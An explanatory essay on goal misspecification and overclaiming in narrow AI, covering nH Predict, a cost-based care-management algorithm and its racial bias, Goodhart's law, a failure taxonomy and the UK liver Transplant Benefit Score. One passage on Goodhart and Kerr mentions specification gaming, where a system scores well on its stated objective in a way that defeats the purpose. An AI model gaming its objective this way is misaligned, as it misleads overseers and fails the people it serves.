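# Goal misspecification and overclaiming in deployed narrow AI systems

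## Background: objectives, development and claims in narrow AI systems

A narrow AI system is built and sold for a single task or a small family of tasks, such as predicting which hospital patients will develop sepsis or ranking the posts in a social media feed. When such a system serves its users badly, the cause is often one of three problems. Goal misspecification is a gap between the system's objective and its users' purpose for it. Engineering-driven development means starting from the available data and methods, and settling the purpose, the domain theory and the test of success later or never. Overclaiming means stating that a system performs better, or in more settings, than the evidence shows.

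nH Predict, a system used by American health insurers, raises all of these concerns. Made by the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth, it estimates how many days of nursing-home rehabilitation a patient will need after an illness or injury. According to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in the newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, the software compares each new patient with a database of about six million others. Ross and Herman, reporters at the health news outlet STAT, followed a patient named Walter, for whom the estimate was 16.6 days. A naviHealth medical director cited that figure two days before her insurer refused further payment. *AI Snake Oil* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) describes what appears to be the same case, an 85-year-old woman whose insurer stopped paying after 17 days, when she was still in severe pain and could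 not push a walker without help.

A system can be designed to predict the wrong thing. A patient wants to stay until she can manage at home, but the obvious data for estimating that time record how long earlier patients actually stayed. "Length of stay is not some biological variable," the physician and algorithmic-bias researcher Ziad Obermeyer told STAT, in a remark that Futurism reprinted. Some people leave because their money or insurance runs out, so records of past stays mix medical need with ability to pay.

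Outsiders know little about what nH Predict's developers built it to achieve. Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in 2023, and in March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over information on how it built the tool and whether the tool was meant to replace doctors. Narayanan and Kapoor's plausible guess is that insurers first wanted a check on nursing homes, which have a financial reason to keep patients indefinitely, and only later used the tool's estimates to save money.

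UnitedHealth and naviHealth told STAT that the nH Predict algorithm was merely a guide, according to the reporters' entry for the Online Journalism Awards. Yet managers set a target of keeping stays within 3% of the days the algorithm projected, and later narrowed it to 1%. The Association of Health Care Journalists (2024) notes that the target made no allowance for differences in patients' health. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive that it does not use nH Predict to decide coverage.

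The available figures are good reasons for suspicion about the denials, but they don't measure the accuracy of nH Predict's estimates. The "90% error rate" repeated online comes from the plaintiffs, who allege that about 90% of appealed denials were reversed and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both numbers are right, appeals overturned roughly 18 of every 10,000 denials, and about 9,980 were never appealed. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), found that insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. However, those denials were refusals to admit patients to a nursing facility, not decisions about when a stay should end.

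### Narrow and general systems

A general system is one that its makers intend for many kinds of task. The term covers today's large language models, agents built from them to carry out tasks with software tools, and hypothetical human-level AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make a related distinction between predictive AI, which forecasts outcomes such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and generative AI, which produces text or images. They think generative AI is immature but improving, and that predictive AI often does not work at all.

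The border between narrow and general systems has blurred because many products sold for one job now consist of a general language model with some instructions and an interface around it. Such a product is still narrow in the sense used here, because it is sold for one task, but it can inherit faults from a model that someone else trained for general use. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes an early example. Google had put a language model that handled negation badly into its search engine, and a user who asked what to do during a seizure got a list of things not to do. Language models have improved a great deal since then and that fault may be long gone, but putting a general model inside a single-purpose product has become more common.

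### From purpose to decision

The design of a predictive system starts with an organisation's purpose, which often concerns something nobody can observe directly, such as how much care a patient needs. Developers translate that purpose into an objective, which is the quantity the system will predict, maximise or minimise. A predictive model's objective is to match a target variable, or label, which is an outcome recorded in past data. The model maps features (facts known about a case beforehand) to that target variable. Finally, somebody writes a rule for turning the prediction into a decision, such as admitting patients to a care programme if they score above a cut-off.

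Misspecification usually enters when developers choose the target variable, because they need a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what people care about. In a well-known case, developers used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for how much care they needed. A system's results can also diverge from what people care about when its predictions are turned into decisions. Suppose nH Predict's estimates were perfect medians of the time that similar patients need. Half of the patients would need longer than the estimate, so an insurer that stopped paying on the predicted day would cut off half of them too early, even though the forecast was sound. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper about general-purpose AI, adds that a trained system does not fully satisfy even its own learning objective, so there is a further gap even if the objective is right.

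In the social sciences, the textbook procedure is to define a concept, design a measure of it and then collect data. Engineering-driven development reverses this order. For *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare and found that they started with whatever data they had. They wanted a target variable to be valid, but also simple, portable, inexpensive and predictable, and they often replaced a candidate that failed one of these criteria. Guerdan and colleagues are fairly sympathetic to this approach, and report inventive solutions that top-down planning would have missed, as well as projects that teams abandoned when no target was good enough.

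However, replacing a target with one that is easier to predict can also lead to overclaiming, which links all three problems. A team that drops the outcomes it cannot predict will end up with one it can, and the system's test score will be high partly for that reason. The score then goes into the sales material, where "predicts the recorded outcome well" easily becomes "identifies the patients who need care" without anyone lying.

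Deployment can inflate the score further. If case managers must keep stays within 1% of the predicted length, actual stays will come to match the predictions, and the model will look very accurate to anyone who later compares the two. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) lists three ways developers can similarly inflate scores on benchmarks, the standard test sets used to compare models: they train on public data that contain the test items, report results selectively, or tune a model to please its raters. The more they do this, the more the score reflects the tuning itself.

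### Goodhart's law and Kerr's folly

The idea behind misspecification is older than machine learning. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart observed, in a discussion of monetary policy, that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for control purposes (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). Most people know Goodhart's law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In machine learning, the measure is a target from the start. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) makes this point about deep learning, where training consists of optimising a measure.

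Strathern's sentence is too strong if taken literally. Let $G$ be the true goal, $M$ the measure and $\xi$ the discrepancy between them, so that $M = G + \xi$. Choosing the cases with the highest $M$ selects partly for high $G$ and partly for high $\xi$. If $G$ and $\xi$ are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and equal variance, the expected value of $G$ is half of $M$ at every value of $M$, so selecting for higher $M$ still raises $G$ on average, but by half as much as it raises $M$.

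When a system ranks cases by a proxy measure and very large errors are more common than very good cases, the top of the ranking fills up with errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends critically on this tail of the error distribution. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation of the measure does not help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) works with the same quantities and also defines a case with no Goodhart effect, where the measure stays informative and the goal rises to its maximum. A proxy is therefore not always bad, but a good overall correlation with the goal is weak reassurance if the system acts only on the most extreme scores, so it is worth checking the proxy at those scores.

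Steven Kerr, a management scholar, described the same problem among people in a paper published the same year as Goodhart's, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. One of his examples was universities, which hope for good teaching but reward publication. He listed a fascination with simple, quantifiable standards as one of the causes, and naviHealth's 1% target is an example of such a standard.

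Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward system at odds with the official aim can then be sensible. This argument has some force for people, since a police officer knows both what the department hopes for and what it rewards, and can give some weight to each. It has much less force for a model that developers train on a single number, because the unrewarded goal appears nowhere in the training. The extreme case is specification gaming, where a system scores well on its stated objective in a way that defeats the purpose. Researchers discuss this problem mostly for general systems.

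### A taxonomy of failures

Raji and colleagues examined whether deployed AI products work at all. They began with a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, crowdsourced from journalism professionals, and kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed and caused harm. They sorted the causes into four classes with ten subdivisions. The examples below are theirs.

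| Class | Kind of failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible | A 2020 project at Harrisburg University to infer "criminality" from a person's appearance |
| | Practically impossible | Predictive policing, since accurate records of where and when crimes occur do not exist |
| Engineering failures | Design | Voice recognition that led the testing company ETS to class 97% of its UK English tests as suspicious |
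| | Implementation | Idaho's formula for disability assistance, built after its makers threw out two-thirds of their records as faulty |
| | Missing safety features | A Nest smoke and carbon monoxide alarm that people could switch off by accident with a wave |
| Post-deployment failures | Robustness | Image classifiers that do worse when lighting or pose changes |
| | Adversarial attack | 3D-printed masks that fool face detection |
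| | Unanticipated interactions | Las Vegas police using unsuitable photographs in almost half of a year's face searches |
| Communication failures | Falsified or overstated capabilities | ScaleFactor's "AI" bookkeeping, most of which accountants did by hand |
| | Misrepresented capabilities | Amazon's face recognition, promoted at confidence thresholds of 80% or 85%, though Amazon later said police should use 95% or 99% |

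In Raji and colleagues' taxonomy of AI failures, misspecification falls partly under practically impossible tasks, where no adequate proxy exists, and partly under design failures, where developers picked the wrong target. Overclaiming falls under communication failures. Raji and colleagues selected cases because they had failed, so their collection shows how products fail but can't be used to estimate how many do.

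Their main argument is that people should ask whether a system works before asking whether it is fair, explainable or open to abuse. Critics, regulators and ethicists, they say, tend to assume that it works. If it does not, it has no benefits to weigh against its drawbacks. Their example is the auditing of hiring software. Auditors check that the selection rate for protected groups reaches 80% of the rate for others, a test that a tool picking applicants at random would, on average, pass. They rarely mention whether the tool identifies good employees.

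This seems right as a rule about what to check first, but the two kinds of question are harder to separate than the rule implies. Raji and colleagues concede that they have no precise definition of functionality, since a product can meet its vendor's specification and still leave the problem unsolved, while "meeting stakeholder expectations" covers most of ethics. They also treat the choice between missing true cases and accusing innocent people as a value judgement. Judging whether a system works therefore requires specifying its purpose and whom it should work for.

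### Measuring performance

Testers need a few terms for the two kinds of mistake. Suppose a system screens 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the condition it looks for.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of examined cases that have the condition, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the system flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the system does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. PPV falls as the condition gets rarer, even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

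The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) describes the scores on which a model's flags are based. It is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4 and three healthy patients score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the sick patient scores higher in five of the six possible sick-healthy pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Because AUROC is computed without choosing a cut-off, it doesn't show how many false alerts a hospital will get.

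The ETS case shows what goes wrong without these distinctions. ETS classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the British Home Office began cancelling visas on that basis. Experts for the two sides later put the error rate at between 1% and 30%. If the error rate means the share of accusations that were wrong (one minus the PPV), between about 340 and 10,200 tests were wrongly classed as invalid. If it means the share of honest candidates whom ETS accused (one minus the specificity), calculating the number of victims requires knowing how many candidates were honest.

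Substantiation is the evidence a seller must hold for a claim when making it. If that evidence comes from testing, the source of the test data matters. External validation means testing a model on data from places or times not used to develop it, preferably by people who did not build it. Even a careful external test, however, compares the system's output with the recorded outcome, which may not be what users need to know. For example, a model could predict almost perfectly, for patients everywhere, the day each one leaves a nursing home, and its users would still not know when a patient was well enough to leave.

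## Finding out what a system actually predicts

A system's name usually describes its purpose, but its target variable may be something quite different. To find out how far apart they are, a buyer or auditor can work through four steps:

1. Write down the purpose, in terms of the decision the system will inform.
2. Find the target variable in the technical documentation or the contract.
3. List the reasons why the target variable could differ from the purpose.
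4. Take people with equal scores and compare them on a measure closer to the purpose.

"Identify high-risk patients" is too vague as a statement of purpose because it doesn't say what the patients are at risk of. "Choose the patients who would benefit most from a dedicated nurse" is better. To find out what a system predicts, a reviewer can ask the vendor which event or number in past records the model learned to match, and over what period. Some systems need a different check because their objective is a handwritten allocation formula, with no target variable.

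*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) has a good list of reasons why a model's label can differ from what its developers want to predict. The list covers a model for Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose developers wanted to alert officials to the people in most need but used the use of homelessness services as their label. That label misses people who sleep in cars, on friends' couches or on the street. Most homeless people in the county use a shelter or similar service at some point, particularly in winter, so the developers predicted use over twelve months, which always includes a winter. In a warmer place the same label would probably miss many more people, and a buyer there would have to redo the list.

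The comparison is between people with equal scores because an organisation treats them alike. If one group is sicker than another at the same score, its members have to be sicker to get the same help. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes an easier test, checking whether the target variable predicts other related outcomes. This test is worth running, but the best-known misspecified label in healthcare would have passed it.

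### The care-management algorithm

That label was the cost of care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial tool that health systems use to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type score roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. NBC News' *Racial bias found in widely used health care algorithm* identifies the tool in the study as Impact Pro. Its maker, Optum, belongs to UnitedHealth, as does naviHealth.

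The tool's stated goal was to predict complex health needs, but it was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending in the coming year from the previous year's insurance claims. Spending differs from need whenever two equally ill people get different amounts of care. Everyone in the study had insurance, but a poor patient may still struggle to reach a clinic or take time off work. Trust also affects how much care patients get. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care if their doctor was Black.

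The researchers obtained the scores, claims and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol than White patients with the same scores. These measurements are a useful second check because patients who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses, which gives a count of diagnosed conditions some of the same weakness as cost.

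To see how this affected places on the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation in which they replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until the next two patients to swap were equally healthy. The Black share of automatically selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure measures the disparity and isn't a forecast of what a better model would achieve. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which nobody can know in advance, and it never brought in sick White patients from below the cut-off.

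The tool predicted cost well. Among patients with a median score, care in the following year cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, it cost $35,541 and $34,059. The tool did not use race, but it used each patient's earlier costs, diagnoses and procedures, which reflected how much care that patient tended to get. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients, so a model that predicts cost accurately has to give Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients.

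Comparing average scores would not have revealed the problem either. Black patients had 1.9 chronic conditions on average, against 1.2 for White patients, but their average scores were close, at the 52nd and 50th percentiles respectively. A quick check of the scores alone might even have suggested that the tool slightly favoured Black patients.

### Why accuracy on the proxy cannot reveal the gap

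Suppose two groups of 100 patients have the same illnesses, but doctors spend $2,000 per condition on group A and $1,500 on group B.

| Conditions per patient | Patients in each group | Spending per patient, group A | Spending per patient, group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| 2 | 30 | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| 3 | 20 | $6,000 | $4,500 |
| 4 | 10 | $8,000 | $6,000 |

A model given last year's spending predicts this year's perfectly, and the programme admits everyone with a predicted cost of $6,000 or more. It takes 30 patients from group A and 10 from group B. An auditor who compares predicted with actual spending will find no errors in either group. If a patient in group $g$ has need $N$ and spending $S = r_g N$, a perfect score is $R = S$, and the patient's need is $R/r_g$. The auditor cannot recover the rate $r_g$ from $R$ and $S$, because they are equal for everyone. The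 auditor needs data on $N$, or on a closer measure of need than spending.

Now suppose a less accurate model uses only the number of conditions. It predicts the average of $1,750 per condition, which is wrong for every patient. With the same cut-off, it admits ten patients from each group, and they are the twenty sickest. A buyer who compared the two models on how well they predict spending would choose the first, which is unfair.

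Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, call a proxy biased if its relationship to the thing people care about differs between groups. Fitting a separate model to each group is a common way to make predictions fairer, but with a biased proxy it can itself introduce unfairness.

Averages can mislead even when the auditor has health data. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) took the synthetic patient records that Obermeyer's team had released and converted the cost-based score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. On average, the prediction was almost right, at 1.35 conditions against 1.36 observed. But it was 0.78 too low for patients with hypertension and many earlier conditions, who made up a third of the records, and too high for healthier patients.

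The score also understated the number of conditions Black patients had by 0.65 more than it did for White patients. Part of this gap arose because 49% of Black patients' records, against 33% of White patients', were in the group whose illness the score understated regardless of race. But within that group, a racial gap of 0.61 conditions remained. The audit needs only patients' features, predictions and outcomes, so a hospital could run it without the vendor's code. Modenesi and colleagues acknowledge, though, that it worked here only because a better outcome than cost was available.

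### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues next trained three models in the same way, each on a different label. The labels were total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients each model ranked in the top 3%, using records held out of training.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
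|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own label, but the differences were no more than about four percentage points, so a team that picked its label by predictive performance would have seen little reason to prefer one to another. The share of Black patients, however, nearly doubled from one model to another.

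Doctors, who made the final decision, corrected only a little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health within each band of scores would have given 26.9%.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. On one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Together they replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the sample, features and training process the same. The excess fell by 84% to 7,758. This is an impressive result for a change of label, but some of it follows from the design, since the new label included health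 and the test was a count of illnesses. Blood pressure or kidney function would have been a more independent test.

Modenesi and colleagues found a similar result in their re-analysis. They trained two models that differed only in their label, one using cost and the other health. The racial gap was 0.47 conditions smaller with the health label. The cost model also overstated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, a gap they did not find with the health label.

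### If the buyer wants to save money

Optum responded to the study by saying that its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", NBC News reported. Predicting cost was also normal in the industry. The Society of Actuaries judged the accuracy of the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost. Hospitals had a financial reason to want such predictions because the patients in the study were covered by risk-based contracts, which, as Government Technology explains, pass financial risk for the cost and quality of care to doctors and hospitals. If the buyer's purpose was to save money, the model's goal may not have been misspecified.

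Predicting spending is right for some purposes. *From Data to Wisdom* (2026) lists pricing, reserving and risk adjustment among the decisions that spending forecasts can inform, and an insurer needs to know what its members will cost before it sets premiums. Care management is different, even for a hospital that cares only about money. The hospital saves the cost of the care that the programme prevents, which may have little to do with the patient's total cost. For example, a patient on dialysis might cost $90,000 whatever a nurse does, while a few calls to a diabetic patient who costs $12,000 might avert an $8,000 hospital stay.

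Obermeyer and colleagues report that care-management programmes reduce some costs, mainly by preventing crises that end in emergency care, but raise spending on primary care and help at home. A buyer who wants savings should therefore prefer the avoidable-cost label. In the experiment, patients selected using that label had a larger share of avoidable costs than those selected using the total-cost label, and 21.0% of them were Black, compared with 14.1% under the total-cost label.

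Saving money and treating illness still conflict, since the chronic-conditions label raised the share further, to 26.7%. No label can settle that conflict, but a hospital that writes down its purpose at the start has to choose openly between the two aims. Even the health label rests on the assumption that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme. Measuring that benefit directly would require estimating how each patient would fare with and without a place in it.

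### Labels since 2019

The study quickly prompted New York's financial and health regulators to tell UnitedHealth to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it, as Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reported. In 2020 the actuarial firm Milliman tested its own risk models using the study's definition of bias. Obermeyer and colleagues said they were continuing to work, unpaid, with Impact Pro's manufacturer and hoped a future version would use a better label.

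Public evidence on what happened next is thin, and it's unclear whether the new label ever reached customers. Modenesi and colleagues, writing in 2026, still had to work with synthetic records based on patients from 2013 to 2015. Researchers are still building models to predict cost. *Healthcare cost prediction for heterogeneous patient profiles using deep learning models* (2025) aims to make these predictions more accurate and equitable for several patient populations, especially those with high needs. But an equitable cost prediction does not guarantee an equitable programme, as the 2019 results showed. A hospital buying such a tool now should ask what its target variable is and not assume that vendors have changed it.

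### Re-arrest and past hiring

Courts and probation services use risk scores to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Nobody records all offences, so developers commonly use re-arrest instead, as Mhasawade and colleagues note. Some offenders escape arrest and the police arrest some innocent people, but uneven policing is the more serious problem. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that policing and arrests tend to focus on poorer neighbourhoods, which biases American crime data against Black people.

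Suppose 40% of the people released into each of two neighbourhoods reoffend, and the police catch half of the reoffenders in one neighbourhood and a quarter in the other. The re-arrest rates are 20% and 10%, so a model that accurately predicts re-arrest will rate people from the heavily policed neighbourhood as twice as risky, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate. Police attention distorts the data here much as medical attention did in the healthcare example, where people who got less of it looked healthier than they were.

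Comparing people with equal scores is much harder in this case. Hospitals had blood tests to compare with the cost of care, but there is no record of the offences that released defendants got away with. Convictions have a similar gap, because most of them begin with an arrest. Outcomes are missing altogether for defendants whom a judge keeps in jail, because they have no chance to be re-arrested. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) uses the term "selective labels" for outcomes available only for people whom an earlier decision selected.

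For their 2025 study, Guerdan and colleagues interviewed data scientists, one of whom had built a model to flag coeliac disease in a general clinic. The model predicted test results well, but doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already looked ill, so the model had learned nothing about everyone else. The team could not solve this problem and dropped the project.

A hiring tool is meant to find people who will do the job well, and the convenient label is whom the company hired before. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool trained on ten years of résumés, most of them from men. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's club. Amazon edited the programs to ignore such terms but could not be sure they would not discriminate in other ways, and it eventually disbanded the team. The tool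 probably learned to imitate past hiring decisions, but this is an inference, because the public account describes the résumés better than the target variable.

An employer could try to improve on such a label by predicting performance reviews. Reviews are closer to merit, but they record a supervisor's opinion, and Obermeyer and colleagues note that race and gender biases affect them as well. Reviews also exist only for applicants the company hired.

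### What measurement research adds

Social scientists have long had to measure things they can't observe, such as intelligence or poverty, which they call constructs. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, applied their methods to computational systems. On this view, a label such as cost is a measurement of a construct such as health need, and developers have to justify it like any other measurement. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarises the two properties Jacobs and Wallach ask for, which are reliability, or whether the measurement stays stable when repeated, and validity, or whether it captures the construct. Validity is a matter of degree, depends on the context, and has seven dimensions. Five of these are enough to show what was wrong with using cost to measure health need.

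| Dimension of validity | Question | Cost as a measure of health need |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does it cover all relevant parts of the construct? | No, it leaves out illness that nobody treated |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the construct? | Broadly, since sicker patients cost more |
| Predictive | Does it predict related outcomes? | Yes, the top 3% by predicted cost had 10.5% of chronic conditions |
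| Discriminant | Does it avoid picking up unrelated things? | No, it also reflects access to care |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on it? | Black patients get fewer places than equally ill White patients |

Cost does well on the dimensions that most resemble a test of accuracy, which helps explain why the industry was content with it. The table also helps list the reasons for a gap more systematically. It will not settle every argument over a label, since even the presence of a disease can be disputed, as with the sepsis models that hospitals use.

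Developers rarely choose a label in a single, deliberate step. For *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, Passi and Barocas (2019) spent six months with a corporate data science team to study how it chose which problem to solve. The team revised the prediction task repeatedly as it found out which data it had and which outcomes it could predict. Passi and Barocas argue that a project's fairness often depends as much on this process as on the finished model, but that people who judge such projects tend to take the problem as given. The documentation may therefore name a label that nobody checked against the system's purpose, so auditors may find it useful to ask which other labels the team considered and why it rejected them.

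Predictive performance often decides which outcome a model is built to predict. Some data scientists interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues had strict cut-offs for performance, such as an AUROC of 0.7, but were flexible about validity. One wanted to predict complications of diabetes and started with heart disease, but it proved hard to predict. The data scientist switched to a measure of kidney function, even though the model's inputs included closely related kidney markers. That was tolerable in a project meant to demonstrate a method, and the data scientist said clinical use would require a stricter standard.

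### When the decision changes the outcome

A label can also be wrong because the system's own decisions affect it. A patient who joins a care-management programme sees nurses and doctors more often, which costs money and may turn up new diagnoses. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) re-analysed the 2019 case, treating high cost as an error-prone test for high medical need. Outside the programme, 37% of patients without high need had high costs (false positives), and 39% of patients with high need did not (false negatives). Among patients in the programme, the rates were 64% and 13%.

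Let $q$ be a patient's true probability of high need, and let $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ be the false positive and false negative rates after decision $t$. The probability that the records show high cost is

$$p_t = (1-\beta_t)\,q + \alpha_t(1-q).$$

If $q$ is 0.30, $p_t$ is about 0.44 for a patient outside the programme and 0.71 for one inside it. A hospital that retrained its model on these records could easily conclude that the patients it had already enrolled needed help most. The effect on the 2019 findings is probably small, because only 1.3% of the records came from enrolled patients and Obermeyer's team checked for a large effect of the programme on health. The problem would matter more for a system whose decisions affect most of the people it scores.

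If developers know the error rates, they can solve the equation for $q$. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues built a training method on this idea that also corrects for how earlier decisions selected people. If the rates are unknown, developers can estimate them by assuming that some patients certainly have high need and others certainly do not. The lowest value of $p_t$ in the data is then $\alpha_t$, and the highest is $1-\beta_t$. The basic method also assumes that, after a given decision, the error rates are the same for every patient. This would be a poor assumption for the care-management data, where equally ill Black and White patients had different costs, so the developers would have to combine the basic method with one that lets the rates vary between groups.

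## Checking what an allocation formula leaves out

Some organisations allocate a scarce good by a stated formula, so a reviewer has no hidden label to look for. The formula can still defeat its purpose through a time limit, a constraint or a badly chosen weight. A reviewer can test for such faults by applying the formula to invented people, changing one fact at a time, and checking for results that nobody would defend. This takes very little data, and the reviewer can do it before the formula is used on real people.

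### The Transplant Benefit Score

In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation in the United Kingdom, began using a Transplant Benefit Score to decide which adult is offered a donated liver first. Before that, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need, according to Allen, Taylor and colleagues in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. The score covers most patients with chronic liver disease or liver cancer, but it applies only to livers from donors who died after a brain injury, about half of the total.

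The health service considered three goals for allocating livers, according to the patient charity British Liver Trust. Allocating by need gives the liver to the sickest patient, by utility to the patient who will live longest afterwards, and by benefit to the patient who gains the most extra life. The health service chose benefit. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* lists the expected results as more life-years from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list.

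For each compatible patient, one model predicts survival on the waiting list and another predicts survival after a transplant from that particular donor. NHS Blood and Transplant defines the score as the difference between the two estimates over five years. Let $S_0(t)$ be the probability that a patient is alive at time $t$ without a transplant, and $S_1(t)$ the probability with one. The score is then

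$$\text{TBS} = \int_0^{5\ \text{years}} \left[S_1(t) - S_0(t)\right] dt,$$

which is the expected number of extra days the patient will live within the next five years. Days lived after the fifth year count for nothing.

Two invented patients show what this does. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that doctors know exactly how long each will live.

| | Anna, aged 30 | Brian, aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
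| Survival without a transplant | 4 years | 1 year |
| Survival with a transplant | 34 years | 13 years |
| Full gain | 30 years | 12 years |
| Gain within five years | 1 year | 4 years |

Brian gets the liver, although Anna would gain 30 years from it and he would gain 12. The formula counts survival only up to a cap, so it credits Anna with one year gained and Brian with four. Raising the cap to ten years would not change the order, because Anna would then be credited with six years and Brian with nine. Anna ranks first only if the cap exceeds 16 years.

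A good argument for giving Brian the liver anyway is that Anna can wait, and if another suitable liver arrives within four years, both live. But this is an argument for allocating by need, and the scheme's stated goal was benefit. The argument also depends on Anna getting a later offer, and her score will rise only as her predicted survival without a transplant falls.

### Effects by age

Researchers tested the score on the records of 1,808 patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh, filling in missing variables with synthetic data. Patients aged 60 or over scored almost twice as high as those aged 25 to 49, although the older patients were no sicker by UKELD, the UK's standard measure of severity.

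| Median, in days | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted survival with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Almost the whole difference comes from predicted survival without a transplant, where the two groups differ by 598 days. They differ by only 26 days in predicted survival with one. Some of the 598 days may reflect a real difference in risk, since older people can be frailer at the same UKELD score, but the researchers warned that biases in the waiting-list data might also have distorted the predictions. They found that some older patients could score high enough for a likely offer even when they were too well to meet the minimum criteria for joining the list. Many younger patients needed a UKELD score above 60, which indicates very urgent disease, before an offer became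 likely.

In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain why the second prediction matters so little. About 85% of patients survive five years after a transplant, so expected survival within the window is around four and a half years for most groups. Because $S_1$ is nearly the same for everyone, the formula ranks patients mainly by $S_0$. The scheme therefore mostly measures need, as the older one did, even though its makers introduced it to take survival after transplant into account.

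Social Care Today's *Liver transplant waiting list limbo enforced on young people*, which repeats figures from a BBC investigation, reports that patients aged 26 to 39 used to wait about 40 days longer than patients over 60, and that the gap had grown to 156 days. This is weaker evidence than the Edinburgh comparison, because a scheme that puts urgent cases first should make less urgent patients wait longer, whatever their age.

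The developers used the cap because they had only five years of follow-up data. However, a patient group had told them in 2015 that the cap would understate the gain for younger patients. Narayanan and colleagues found no mention of this effect even in a 2024 paper in which the developers discussed the scheme's limitations. In a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), seven patient organisations ask for more weight on the years gained after the fifth, now that more data exist. The example of Anna and Brian suggests that this would require predictions far beyond five years, which are much less certain.

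### Cancer and quality of life

The original model also wrongly predicted that a patient with chronic liver disease would live longer without a transplant if he had liver cancer than if he didn't, with everything else the same. This lowered his score. In the first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic, patients with cancer rarely got livers through the score.

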